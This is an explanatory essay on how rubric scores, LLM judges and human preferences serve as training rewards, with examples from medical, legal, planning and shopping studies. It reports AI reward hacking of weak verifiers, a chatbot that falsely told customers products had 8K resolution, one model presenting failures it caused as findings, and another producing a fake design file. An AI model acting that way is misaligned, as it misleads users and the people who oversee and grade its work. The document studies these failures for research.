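| Total | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The first three are presence criteria, which a text meets by containing something, whether or not it is useful there. They carry eight of the ten points, so the slogans win easily even though they give no one a reason to visit.

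A good advertisement can meet all four criteria and score 10 on this rubric, but a model can earn eight points even if it is told only that the shop sells second-hand paperbacks.

The developer could rewrite the criteria.

| Criterion | Points available | Slogans | Plain notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| States what is on offer and its price | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives a true reason to come today, not another day | 4 | 0 | 4 |
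| Says where the shop is and when the offer ends | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no sentence that would suit any bookshop on any day | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The plain notice loses two points for not giving an address, which is fair unless the owner plans to display the notice in the shop window. The judge needs the owner's facts to apply this rubric, since an invented price would otherwise score as well as a real one.

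The new rubric is also based on the assumption that specific reasons attract people and a lively tone does not. That could be wrong, since people are bad at predicting the results of advertising. Rewriting the rubric only means that whoever writes the criteria, rather than the rater, has to guess what works.

### Credit for things the text doesn't contain

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the effects of training a model on such scores. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. A verifier, which is an LLM judge, decided which criteria each answer met. In each field they trained the model once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. A panel of three stronger models, which took no part in the training, also checked the same answers. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per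 cent of criteria in medicine and 76 per cent in science. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent in both.

To track errors during training, the researchers compared the model's answers every 25 steps and identified the criteria the verifier had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
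|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the new credit was for things the panel couldn't find in the answers. Two larger models trained on the medical questions with the same verifier showed a similar rise.

The rate covers only new credit, so it doesn't mean that 65 per cent of the medical model's total reward was false. It could also rise without the model getting better at exploiting the verifier's errors, because once real improvements run out, a growing share of new credit will come from an unreliable verifier giving inconsistent verdicts.

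Results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, suggest that the problem was real but limited. Training with the weak verifier raised the model's score from 0.214 to 0.293, but further training lowered it to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, which fell into three groups. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion, as if an advertisement got full credit for "names the offer and its deadline" without giving a deadline. In 35 per cent, the verifier credited something the answer only implied. For example, "Hurry in today!" might earn credit for giving a reason to come when it only suggests that there is one. In the other 29 per cent, the verifier accepted something on roughly the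 right topic, such as "amazing deals" where the criterion asked for a price.

The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but the mix of types was nearly the same. Detailed criteria evidently don't guarantee careful checking. The Polish exam is another example, since GPT-4o gave high marks there to judgments that cited the wrong law.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

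A perfect verifier wouldn't help if the rubric rewarded the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubrics by having the panel compare medical answers from the original model with those from the model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they did not see it.

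Without the rubric, the panel also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved completeness but made everything else worse. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The overall score also fell in the other three training runs, though by only 0.31 points in science with the strong verifier.

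The judges without the rubric were still told to score conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which may explain some of their dislike of the longer answers. Every judge was a language model. The researchers checked the panel's verdicts on single criteria against those of medical and science experts, but they didn't ask any patients or doctors which answers they preferred overall.

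The makeup of the rubrics is a likely explanation for the reversal. In a sample of 500 medical rubrics, presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and only 8.6 per cent was for getting facts right or avoiding faults. The trained model met 42.5 per cent of the presence criteria, up from 27.6 per cent, but only 49.6 per cent of the others, down from 51.6 per cent. The facts an answer should mention are easy to list in a rubric, but there are too many ways an answer could mislead or ramble to list them all.

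This link is correlational. As training went on, answers to the same question that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer and contain more false claims. These answers did not contain a higher proportion of false claims, which suggests that the model was making more claims rather than becoming less careful with each one. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on rubrics with fewer presence criteria, so they can't say that these criteria caused the decline.

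A presence criterion also doesn't always reward form. About half of the total weight was for specific statements of fact, such as how blood changes during pregnancy, and a patient may need those facts. Disclaimers are closer to a genre marker, since advice to see a doctor is typical of medical answers whether or not it helps. Disclaimers rose most among the types of criterion the researchers counted, from 26 to 60 per cent. But they carried only 8.4 per cent of the weight, so most of the extra reward came not from sounding medical but from covering more content.

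A side result suggests that some of this training may be unnecessary. The original model's medical answers earned about 25 per cent of the available points from the panel. Training with the weak verifier raised this to 38 per cent at best, but putting the rubric in the original model's instructions raised it to 75 per cent. A bookshop owner could likewise tell the model what the advertisement needs, though a high rubric score would not prove that the advertisement is good.

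### Attempts at repair

Researchers proposed several remedies in 2026, but they disagree about what is wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to using the same criteria at every training step. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" also appear in many rubrics, so a model can earn those points on many questions by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. The researchers randomly leave out 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric at each step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

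GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and a stronger model checked the results. Dropping about half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average late-training science score from 50.4 to 57.4. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, for a smaller model. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

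Dropout is unlikely to fix a rubric that mostly rewards the wrong things. Yang and colleagues show that, on average, it shrinks the differences in reward between answers without changing which answer scores higher. In the first bookshop rubric, dropping the call-to-action criterion produces a tie at 5 points, while dropping any of the other three leaves the slogans ahead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points, which lets a model make up for missing the one thing that matters by meeting easier criteria. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's medical answers to see what changed the reward. Merely naming a checklist item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

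Their remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model using two scores. Coverage measures how well an answer meets HealthBench's criteria for that question. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, using separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were kept out of training.

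| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the ordinary sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. The model trained on the rewritten groups met both criteria with a reply about half as long.

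Length wasn't the main cause, because making answers 42 per cent shorter barely helped. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential either, since giving one overall score with the whole checklist in view worked about as well, and so did partial credit within groups. All three methods avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results. But none of them restored appropriateness to its level before training, so adding up separate scores can't be the whole problem.

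The effect of grouping also depends on which criteria go together. If the bookshop's offer and reason form one group worth five points, and the call to action and lively tone form another, both advertisements score five. Moving the call to action into the first group would leave the plain notice with no points and the slogans with two for their tone.

Medicine was the worst case in this study, but writing improved. Two LLM judges that saw no rubric preferred the model trained on the ordinary weighted sum in nearly every pair of writing samples. Naming a rubric item without developing it brought no detectable reward in writing, and the researchers leave open why the writing improved. WritingPreferenceBench showed that LLM judges are unreliable at assessing style, so these two may just have shared the training judge's preferences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that advertisements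 and stories would turn out like the medical answers.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the rubric as the model learns. Fan and Yoon first showed that some judges depend little on the content a criterion asks for. They had a language model edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit, deleting everything needed to meet a particular criterion but keeping the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 per cent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 per cent.

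In one example, a patient with a stent asked how often to have checkups and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit anyway. A judge is more likely to make this mistake when the criterion is worded "considers the patient's location" than when it is worded "asks for the patient's location".

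After each stage of training, Fan and Yoon's method rewrites a criterion that the model's answers have shown to be vague. It keeps the change only if it makes the judge agree more with a reference panel on other answers. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing. During training, the judge gives three separate scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether it supports that content. Only the lowest of the three counts.

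Revising the rubric during training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench questions to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training with a fixed rubric and 8.8 for no training. But another training algorithm scored slightly higher with a fixed rubric, at 13.3. Retraining from scratch on the final, revised rubric gave only 9.0, so better wording alone does not explain the gain. Fan and Yoon trained each model only once, so differences this small could be partly luck.

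Other proposals came out in October. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines the rubric score with precision, the share of an answer's content that is necessary and correct. The reward is their weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Suppose only one of the four slogans is necessary and correct, so their precision is 0.25. With equal weights, their rubric score of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.38. The plain notice, with a rubric score of 0.5, gets a reward of 0.67 if both its sentences count as necessary, but a judge might easily call the one about the plumber unnecessary, which would leave the reward at 0.5.

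### Rubrics against choices

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) combines rubric scores with an overall preference so that each might catch what the other misses. JudgmentBench tests how well each works alone. Its researchers recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge AI-written documents for 30 tasks typical of large law firms. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task.

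Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgment. For each task, a lawyer either scored one document from each of the three levels with the rubric or compared the three in pairs. The researchers then checked how well the results matched the intended order.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
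|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single comparisons in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The choices did far better in less than half the time, but the first row makes individual lawyers look more reliable than they were because it pools about 17 choices for each pair of levels in a task. If 17 people judge independently and each has a 66.9 per cent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 93 per cent of the time. Pooling rubric scores doesn't help in this way if the criteria overlook whatever makes one document better.

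That seems to have happened often. About three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons between documents from different levels were ties. The criteria mostly concerned completeness, and a document can mention every required point without analysing any of them well.

But the lawyers may have been choosing the longer document. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, so a rater who only counted words would have chosen it almost every time. To test this, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the rewritten documents. They chose the excellent document 43.7 per cent of the time, down from 70.3 per cent.

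A simple model separates the advantage linked to length, L, from the rest, Q:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length was associated with about 66 per cent of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The remaining share is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 57 per cent. The model assumes that the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else. If the rewriting also added useful analysis, some of L reflects quality that the lawyers were right to reward.

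Without the effect of length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent document about 57 per cent of the time. That isn't far above the 54.2 per cent for rubrics, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the longer documents. Choosing also had a smaller advantage over rubrics among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, at 55.7 against 50.6 per cent.

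The study doesn't show that either method measures functional quality, because the "right" order was the one Claude had been asked to produce and no client relied on the documents. The rubrics may have failed because they were poor, and others might do better. The researchers also compared the methods only as ways to judge documents, so a model trained on choices could still be worse than one trained on rubrics.

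Adding criteria for faults, the obvious remedy, can make rankings less accurate. When GPT-5.4 applied the lawyers' rubrics, it deducted an average of 1.9 points from intermediate documents and 3.0 from excellent ones. Ignoring the deductions made its ranking much more accurate. The excellent documents may have contained more errors because they were longer, or GPT-5.4 may have found faults that weren't there. Either way, penalties can favour a short document that attempts less.

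### From a checklist to a useful criterion

A criterion that checks whether something is present can be useful if a text can hardly meet it without doing some of its job. For the bookshop's stock program, "has a comment" and "mentions that the supplier's file ends with a grand total" both check for presence. The comment "Remove the last row" meets the first but not the second. The second is the useful one, because a comment that meets it tells the reader why the row is removed.

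Developers can test for this before training a model. Fan and Yoon's deletion test works for advertisements too. If the owner deletes the deadline and the plumber from the notice, it should lose its credit for giving a reason to come today. If it doesn't, either the criterion is too vague or the judge is careless. Developers can also change a fact. Fan and Yoon pair each prompt with a version that differs in one relevant detail, so that a general answer can't meet both rubrics. If the bookshop's sale ended on Saturday instead of tonight, the notice would have to change, but the slogans would suit both sales. A criterion that the slogans meet in both cases doesn't measure whether the advertisement fits the offer.

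A developer also has to decide which failures a text can make up for by doing well on other criteria. A lively tone can reasonably make up for a missing exclamation mark, but not for a false price. Raising the weight of an essential criterion may not be enough if a long list of minor ones can still outweigh it.

Even a criterion that passes all these tests can rest on a wrong idea of what works. "Gives a true reason to come today" is specific and hard to fake, but an ad that meets it may not bring anyone into the shop. Meta trained AdLlama on clicks, so it didn't have to write such criteria.

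The criteria closest to a text's purpose are the hardest to check. Anyone can see whether an advertisement contains a price, but a judge has to imagine the reader to decide whether it gives "this reader" a reason to come. The criterion "is worth reading twice" describes a poem's job well, but a judge applying it is no better off than one with no rubric.

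## What happens when a text is judged by using it?

Researchers can test a text by giving it to a reader and seeing what that person manages to do with it, rather than asking a judge to imagine the reader. Balepur and colleagues built a website called Planorama to do this for the step-by-step plans described in the first section. Its 126 participants chose between plans 5,584 times and used plans to attempt questions 4,388 times.

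After choosing between two plans, each participant followed one assigned at random. The site showed it one step at a time, next to a calculator for mathematics or a search tool for trivia. Four language models had written the plans, with instructions never to reveal the answer or any intermediate result. Without that rule, the most helpful plan would simply have given the answer, and a model trained on participants' success would have learned to write answers instead of plans.

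### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because anyone who had finished with one would already know the answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore had to compare different people, who might differ in skill. Their item response model gives the chance of a correct first answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that it sets a person against a question instead of one text against another.

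Suppose γ is 1, and the question has a difficulty of 1 with plan A and 0 with plan B. A strong participant with a skill of 1.5 gets plan A and succeeds 62 per cent of the time. A weaker participant with a skill of −0.5 gets plan B and succeeds 38 per cent of the time. Plan A has the higher success rate only because the stronger participant used it. If they swapped plans, the strong participant would succeed 82 per cent of the time and the weaker one 18 per cent, so both do better with plan B. The model can correct for this because both participants also answered other questions, which indicate their skill.

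A second equation does the same for speed. It uses only correct answers, because a long failed attempt could mean either confusion or determination. Both equations use the same difficulty score. Since the two plans are for the same question, any difference in difficulty comes from the plans. Simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusions, so the findings don't depend on this model.

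### Little better than a coin toss

The table shows how often each method picked the plan that helped people more.

| Basis for picking the plan | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority choice | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Which plan helped a GPT-4o agent more | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

The figures count a tie as half right. They imply that the majority chose the more helpful plan for 152 of the 300 questions and the less helpful one for 129, with an even split on the other 19. The site had asked people about effects rather than what they liked, which seemed to help with anti-vaping advertisements but wasn't enough here.

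People may have judged better than these figures suggest, because the measure of helpfulness was noisy. Each plan had only eight or nine users on average. If 75 per cent of people would answer correctly with one plan and 65 per cent with the other, the better plan would score higher on accuracy only about two times in three in samples that small. Even a perfect judge would then seem wrong on about a third of the questions. Balepur and colleagues report a clear gap in results between the better and worse plans in each pair, but they used those same results to decide which plan was better, and that would produce a gap even between identical plans.

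Another comparison avoids this problem. Since the site assigned plans at random, some people got the plan they had just chosen and others got the one they had rejected. Both groups were about equally accurate and fast. This counts against the idea that people know what suits them personally even when the majority is wrong. People benefited little from getting the plan they wanted, either because they chose badly or because the two plans were often about equally useful.

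The reward models did worst at predicting which plan would help the GPT-4o agent, a program that followed the plans using similar tools. They were right only 35 to 43 per cent of the time, so they consistently favoured some feature of the plans that made the agent's task harder. Because the six models mostly chose the same plans, their results are closer to a single finding than to six independent ones.

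### What made a plan attractive

Balepur and colleagues measured five surface features of each plan, including its length and how many words it shared with the question. The features explained 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in participants' votes but almost none of the variation in helpfulness. The preference for shorter plans was partly justified for trivia, where shorter plans helped more, but length made no measurable difference to how well the mathematics plans worked.

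People also preferred mathematics plans that repeated the same words. Balepur and colleagues suspect that such plans look well structured, as when "find y" follows "find x". Parallel steps are typical of written instructions, so this may be a case of genre-conformity bias. But repetitive wording could also make a plan easier to follow, and nobody varied the wording of a plan while keeping the method the same.

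The researchers then read all 129 pairs in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had faults that appeared only in use. For example, one question was which country the Auckland Aces' sport came from. Most people preferred a plan that looked this up in one search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer.

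For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred a plan with the livelier instruction to find his "biggest box office hit" to one that mentioned his "major films". Five people searched for the livelier phrase and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which didn't help them answer the question. Of those with the preferred plan, 67 per cent answered correctly, while everyone with the other plan did. In a mathematics question, every participant chose a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer. The correct plan ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result, which may have put them off.

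Other choices seemed to reflect familiarity. One question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked how many three-point shots she averaged per game. Most people preferred the plan of working with totals and dividing by the number of games at the end, but only 30 per cent of those who followed it got the right answer. Everyone who followed the other plan, which was to solve for a single game, got it right.

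These explanations are guesses, because the researchers already knew which plan had done better when they read each pair. With so few users per plan, some of the 129 results will also have been due to chance.

In a sample of 100 failed attempts with unhelpful plans, the person or agent usually failed by carrying out a sound step badly. One plan included counting the letters in "Jessica", and the participant counted six instead of seven. A judge checking that plan for errors would have found none. But since most of the plans were valid, the study shows little about whether people can tell a good plan from a seriously faulty one, which is often easier. It also covers only questions with one right answer that a person can find in three minutes.

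### Memory aids and hospital monitors

Some of the same researchers had earlier run a similar test on mnemonics, which link a new word to a simpler one that sounds like it. To remember "benevolent", a student might think of a kind boss who gives employees benefits. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), 45 students learned vocabulary for a graduate admissions exam using a flashcard app. When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of two AI-written mnemonics, asked for a rating out of five and counted how many attempts the student needed to learn the word. When a student got a word right, the app showed both mnemonics and asked which would help more.

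Excluding ties, the higher-rated mnemonic taught the word faster in 50.7 per cent of 73 pairs. The mnemonic preferred in direct comparisons was faster in only 40.7 per cent of 59 pairs. Ratings had almost no correlation with the number of attempts a student needed (−0.06).

With only 59 pairs, the figure of 40.7 per cent could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that students favoured worse mnemonics. The learning scores were also noisy, because each pair had feedback from only a few students. And attempts within one study session are a poor measure of whether students will remember a word in the exam. The researchers kept students' opinions because a bizarre or offensive mnemonic might work and still be a bad one. They trained their model on ratings, choices and learning combined, then had two experts on mnemonics assess its output. The experts judged it about as good as GPT-4's,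 but they too were judging the text and didn't measure what anyone learned from it.

The same kind of gap appeared long before chatbots. Law, Freer and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, showed 40 neonatal intensive care doctors and nurses records of real patients' heart rate, blood oxygen and similar measurements. Half of the cases appeared as graphs and half as summaries in which two experts described the changes without interpreting them medically. For each case, the staff picked actions from a list of 18. They chose more of the appropriate actions with the text, and just as quickly, but most said they preferred the graphs.

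The staff's preference for graphs resembles genre-conformity bias, because a graph is the usual form for this kind of information on a ward. But staff may have had good reasons for it. A graph on a monitor updates by itself, whereas each summary took experts a lot of work.

The change of format also does not explain all of the benefit. In *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008) repeated the test with 35 staff and added summaries written by a computer program. The experts' text again led to the best decisions, but the program's text was only about as useful as the graphs. A later systematic review, *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, likewise reports that computer-written summaries did not improve decisions. The experts had left out false signals, such as a sudden drop in a reading when a sensor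 falls off, while staff with graphs had to recognise these for themselves. In both experiments, staff made their choices on a screen without examining the baby, so neither shows that any patient would have done better.

### Rating after the consequences

These tests need someone to use every text. *RLHS* proposes hindsight feedback, which may take less work: raters see a simulated outcome before giving feedback. The paper tests this method on chatbots that help customers choose products, restaurants and online courses.

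In the shopping version, the customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the products' details. The customer asks questions, then buys one of three products or none. With ordinary feedback, the customer then rates the chatbot. Hindsight feedback delays the rating until the customer learns whether the purchase met the requirement. During training, a language model played the customer and simulated the outcome, so developers needed no human raters.

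The two kinds of rating differ in what they average over:

- rating on the spot: the average value of the customer's choice, given what the customer now believes about the product
- rating in hindsight: the average value of the same choice, given what the simulator predicts about the product

A chatbot can raise the rating a customer gives on the spot by making the customer believe something false, but this can't raise the rating given in hindsight, because the simulator doesn't see the conversation.

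The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. They scored the benefit to each customer as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on whether a cheaper product would also have met the customer's needs.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on ratings on the spot | Chatbot trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
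| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one had left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The customers couldn't check the claim, and nothing in the friendly conversation gave them reason to doubt it.

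This is the best evidence so far that changing when people rate a text can make a trained model more useful. But the participants' requirements were made up, they spent none of their own money, and the chatbots used small models. The simulated customers who supplied the training ratings may also have been easier to mislead than real ones.

The simulation could be wrong, so the researchers also tried a much weaker simulator, the small chatbot model itself. The average benefit in simulated tests fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings. Moderate errors therefore did limited harm, at least where the simulator only had to determine whether a product had a certain feature.

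The simulation can also stop too soon. The paper proves that the error from stopping early shrinks as the simulation covers more time. If each week counts for nine tenths as much as the week before, 11 weeks of simulation leave out up to 31 per cent of the total value, and 41 weeks leave out only about 1 per cent. This result limits only the error from missing outcomes, so it doesn't help if the simulated outcomes are false. It would also be of little use to the reader of a legal memo if the dispute arose two years later.

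Advertisements are even harder to judge this way because they work by changing what their readers do. A television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot says about it, so the simulator can ignore the conversation. But to predict how many people will visit the bookshop, the simulator has to read the advertisement, so slogans can influence the simulator as well as the rater. If it had learned the same folk wisdom as the practitioners in Dooskin's study of web pages, it might predict that slogans would draw a crowd. Raters who already mistakenly favored slogans would then have false evidence that they work.

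Code comments are more promising, because a developer can observe the real consequences of using them instead of simulating them. An AI agent could change the bookshop's stock program using only one of the two comments as guidance, and the rater could check whether the total was still correct. A good result would show that the comment helps agents, though people might need different help.

### Graded by the people who need the work

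Another way to judge a text by its use is to have it graded by people who would otherwise have to fix it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

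Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model's score in an earlier round was the share of rubric items its work met. A score of 65 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model has done 65 per cent of the job, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work from that round if an employee had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own set-up had caused them. A rater who only read the write-up could easily have missed the mistake.

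The 17-point gap shows that models with similar benchmark scores can produce work that differs greatly in usability. It isn't evidence that raters reward form, because the two models tied on benchmarks, not on people's preferences. The size of the gap is less certain because there were few tasks. The October round had 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's graders are experts applying a rubric, so the gap reflects informed judgment rather than a measured outcome. They may have given some credit for matching Epoch's own style, which another employer wouldn't need.

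Using language models as graders would save time, but Hong found that they rated their own output above better human work. They may also fail to inspect the work properly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake that GPT-5.5 produced for a three-dimensional design project. To detect it, a judge had to open the project file and examine the shapes inside. An AI judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do this. A human client would probably discover the problem when they tried to use the file.

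### A check for each kind of text

Planorama cost about $4,000, or roughly $13 for each pair of plans. That was for tasks of three minutes at most, and some participants worked for course credit. Other texts need longer tests or more expensive readers.

Suppose a better memo raises the share of lawyers who give a client the right advice from 60 to 80 per cent. By the formula used earlier for clicks, detecting this takes about 79 lawyers per version, or 158 hours for both versions if each lawyer needs an hour. Testing a comment takes less time. Suppose 30 per cent of programmers delete the line that removes the grand total when the comment only restates the line, and 10 per cent delete it when the comment explains the line. Detecting this difference takes about 59 programmers per version, or about 20 hours for both versions at ten minutes each.

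| Text | Feasible outcome check | Cost or delay | What it misses | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Show each version to randomly chosen readers and count clicks or sales | About 175,000 views per version for a small difference in clicks, and millions for sales | Harm to the shop's reputation, and sales made much later | Tease readers, or promise a bargain the shop doesn't offer |
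| Legal memo | Have lawyers advise a client using the memo, on a question a court has already settled | About 158 hours of lawyers' time in the example above | Unsettled questions, and whether the memo is honest about its doubts | Repeat a ruling seen in training instead of working out the answer |
| Poem | Let readers keep several poems and see which they reread over the next month | A month, and many readers, since most may reread none | A poem that means a great deal to a few people, or only years later | Use a catchy rhyme or a shocking line that brings readers back briefly |
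| Code comment | Have programmers new to the code change it, and count their mistakes | About 20 hours of programmers' time in the example above, or less with AI agents | Mistakes that the chosen change doesn't tempt anyone to make | Warn about everything, so that some warning always fits the test |

Most of these exploits have partial remedies. A developer can reject advertisements with false claims before counting clicks, since a model like AdLlama could otherwise be rewarded for making them. Memos can cover rulings published after the model's training ended. Programmers can be given a change that the model had no information about when it wrote the comment, and the test can count their reading time, so that a page of warnings lowers the score. This test would cover the reasons behind a line of code, which round-trip checking mostly misses, and could be used alongside a maintainer's decision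 about whether to merge the change.

Balepur and colleagues suggest running these checks on selected training pairs rather than all of them, and bringing in experts where outcomes are expensive to measure or hard to define. They also warn against training on outcomes alone, since people may not want to use a text that is good for them but unpleasant to read.

The check in the table is a poor measure of a poem. People may reread a poem because it puzzles them or because they are learning it for a wedding, and an advertising jingle could easily pass. A developer therefore has to rely on the judgment of experienced poetry readers if the poem is meant for publication, or of the aunt if it is for her birthday.

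Some legal memos can't be judged by their outcome either. If the advice keeps a client out of court, no ruling will ever show whether it was right. A ruling may also take years, and one result is weak evidence about a memo that gave a 70 per cent chance of winning, since the client would lose three times in ten even if that estimate were right. A lawyer who knows the field has to judge the reasoning, with enough time to look up the citations. Similarly, a code comment that explains why a programmer rejected another design might not prevent a mistake for five years, so the best available judge is a maintainer who knows the program's history.
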